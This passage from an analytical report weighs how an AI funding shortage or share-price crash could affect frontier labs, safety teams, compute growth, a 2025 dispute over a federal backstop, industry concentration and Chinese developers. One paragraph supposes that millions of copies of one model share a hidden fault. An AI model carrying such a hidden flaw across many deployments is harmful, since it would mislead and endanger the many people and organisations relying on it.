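| 2027 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 2028 | 27 | 9 |

By the end of 2028, the world would have a third as much compute as on the old trend, putting it about a year behind. Training runs could keep growing for longer. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI pointed out that labs could make them five times larger each year for another year or two by moving compute from other uses. Mythos used only a small part of Anthropic's capacity, so labs still have room to shift more compute to training.

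Safety staff would have less influence if money ran short at all the AI companies at once. Resignations put pressure on OpenAI in 2026, when other labs were eager to hire. A researcher's threat to quit over a rushed release is much weaker if nobody else is hiring.

### If share prices collapse

A small example of this came in October 2026, when some investors reduced their commitments to OpenAI's funding round while AI shares were falling (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

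A crash in share prices would make selling shares a much more expensive way to raise money. At its flotation price, Anthropic could raise $20 billion by selling about 1.3% of the company. If its value fell by 80%, to $300 billion, it would have to sell about 6% to raise the same amount. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by almost 80% between 2000 and 2002.

Labs also pay their staff partly in shares. Replacing those shares with cash would probably add more than $10 billion a year to OpenAI's cash burn. The company might also have to abandon its listing.

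Anthropic would still have the roughly $210 billion it raised before the crash. That is about three times the computing bill due in the year after September 2026, although later bills will be larger. Anthropic's founders control the vote, so they could keep spending even if other shareholders objected. Google and Microsoft would still have profits, but their shareholders might demand that they build less. Zuckerberg could ignore similar demands at Meta.

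The companies with the most cash could buy a failing lab's compute, or the whole lab. US competition authorities might allow a purchase they would normally block, because merger rules make some allowance for a company that would otherwise fail. Training would slow most if the crash also frightened lenders. A fall in share prices could lead to a wider credit shortage, because Broadcom's guarantees are worth less if investors doubt that Broadcom can pay.

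Safety research outside the labs would also suffer. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of independent AI safety work, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, which is largely Anthropic shares. A crash could therefore reduce donations just as labs were dismissing their own safety staff.

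### Would a shortage give people more time?

If spending stopped growing, the one-year delay by the end of 2028 would give governments more time to write rules and researchers more time to test safeguards. This is probably the best argument that a funding shortage would make AI safer.

A funding shortfall would slow AI progress by less than a year if labs used their remaining compute better. Patel estimates that labs already use about 60% of their compute for research and development, and he expects that share to rise. Weak sales would also leave more chips for research. Researchers keep finding ways to get more from each chip, and AI does a growing part of their work.

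The extra time would also do little good if nobody used it. A government dealing with a financial crisis might pay less attention to AI, and a lab that had just cut its safety team would be less able to test its next model. An early shortage would probably do less damage than a late one, because by 2029 AI companies could owe trillions of dollars and might have much more dangerous models to manage.

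### Fewer companies, with more power

Even without a crisis, Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be taking half of all new AI compute by the end of 2027, and to control most of the world's usable supply a year later. He thinks only Meta and SpaceX could plausibly become a third major competitor, because they can pay for data centres before finding customers. If OpenAI failed, a company that is already very large would probably take its place.

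A race with fewer competitors could be safer, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but each competitor's mistakes would matter more. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that the number of AI workers a frontier lab can run grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a lab that started with 10 million would have more AI workers than there are people in the world within three years. If they were all copies of one model with a hidden fault, most of the world's workers would have that fault.

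A shortage of money could leave fewer companies able to train the best models but many more selling models slightly behind the frontier. Dylan Patel says anyone can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download a free model such as China's Kimi, and earn more than the rent by selling access to it. If a crash made chips cheaper, that business would be easier to enter.

### The 2025 dispute over a federal backstop

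In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee could help companies borrow to buy AI chips. After an outcry, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that her wording had confused her point.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier companies, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. But a week before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

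Sacks's argument works well if one lab fails for its own reasons. It is much weaker if credit becomes scarce or share prices crash, because several labs and cloud companies could be in trouble at once. Insurers that had lent to them would also lose money, and politicians would worry about losing the lead to China. In August 2025, the government also showed that it would support a company it considered strategically important by agreeing to take a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel.

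Lenders who expect a government rescue may take more risk even if the government never promises one. The interest rates on the main guaranteed part and the unguaranteed part of Anthropic's chip loan differ by 2.75 percentage points. If lenders cut their rates by that much, borrowers would save $27.5 billion a year on $1 trillion of AI debt. AI companies would then build more, and taxpayers would carry some of the risk.

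A government rescue might make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on its terms. The government could demand independent safety tests in return for money, which lenders have had little reason to do. But if it took shares in a lab, it would profit from faster growth, and it might care more about beating China than about testing. Higher interest rates could also make a rescue harder to afford. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a rise of one percentage point would increase the share of US tax revenue spent on government debt from 20% to 25% within five years.

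### Would Chinese developers gain?

Chinese labs depend much less on the American boom. Dylan Patel estimates that China receives less than 10% of the world's new AI compute, and that most leading Chinese labs have no more than 100 to 200 megawatts each. Yet their models are not far behind. Customers trying to save money already use them, and would probably use them more in a downturn.

The timing could also help China. Patel expects its chip production to rise sharply in 2028, around when OpenAI could run out of cash. Chinese investors are more cautious about startups than American ones, he says, but the state spends heavily on industries it has chosen to support. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba also have profitable businesses that can pay for AI.

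Still, a crash would not immediately give China more compute than the United States. Patel thinks China will have at most 30 gigawatts in 2028, much of it using weaker chips. OpenAI and Anthropic would need about 100 gigawatts between them by then to keep growing at their recent rate. If a funding shortage left them with half of that, they would still have more than all of China, even without Google and Meta.

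Chinese labs couldn't easily take advantage of cheap American chips either. Export controls limit what they can buy, and Parekh describes new restrictions on their use of rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They also learn from American models, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. A shortage of money would probably narrow the American lead without ending it, but even that could persuade Washington to rescue American labs and tell them to move faster.
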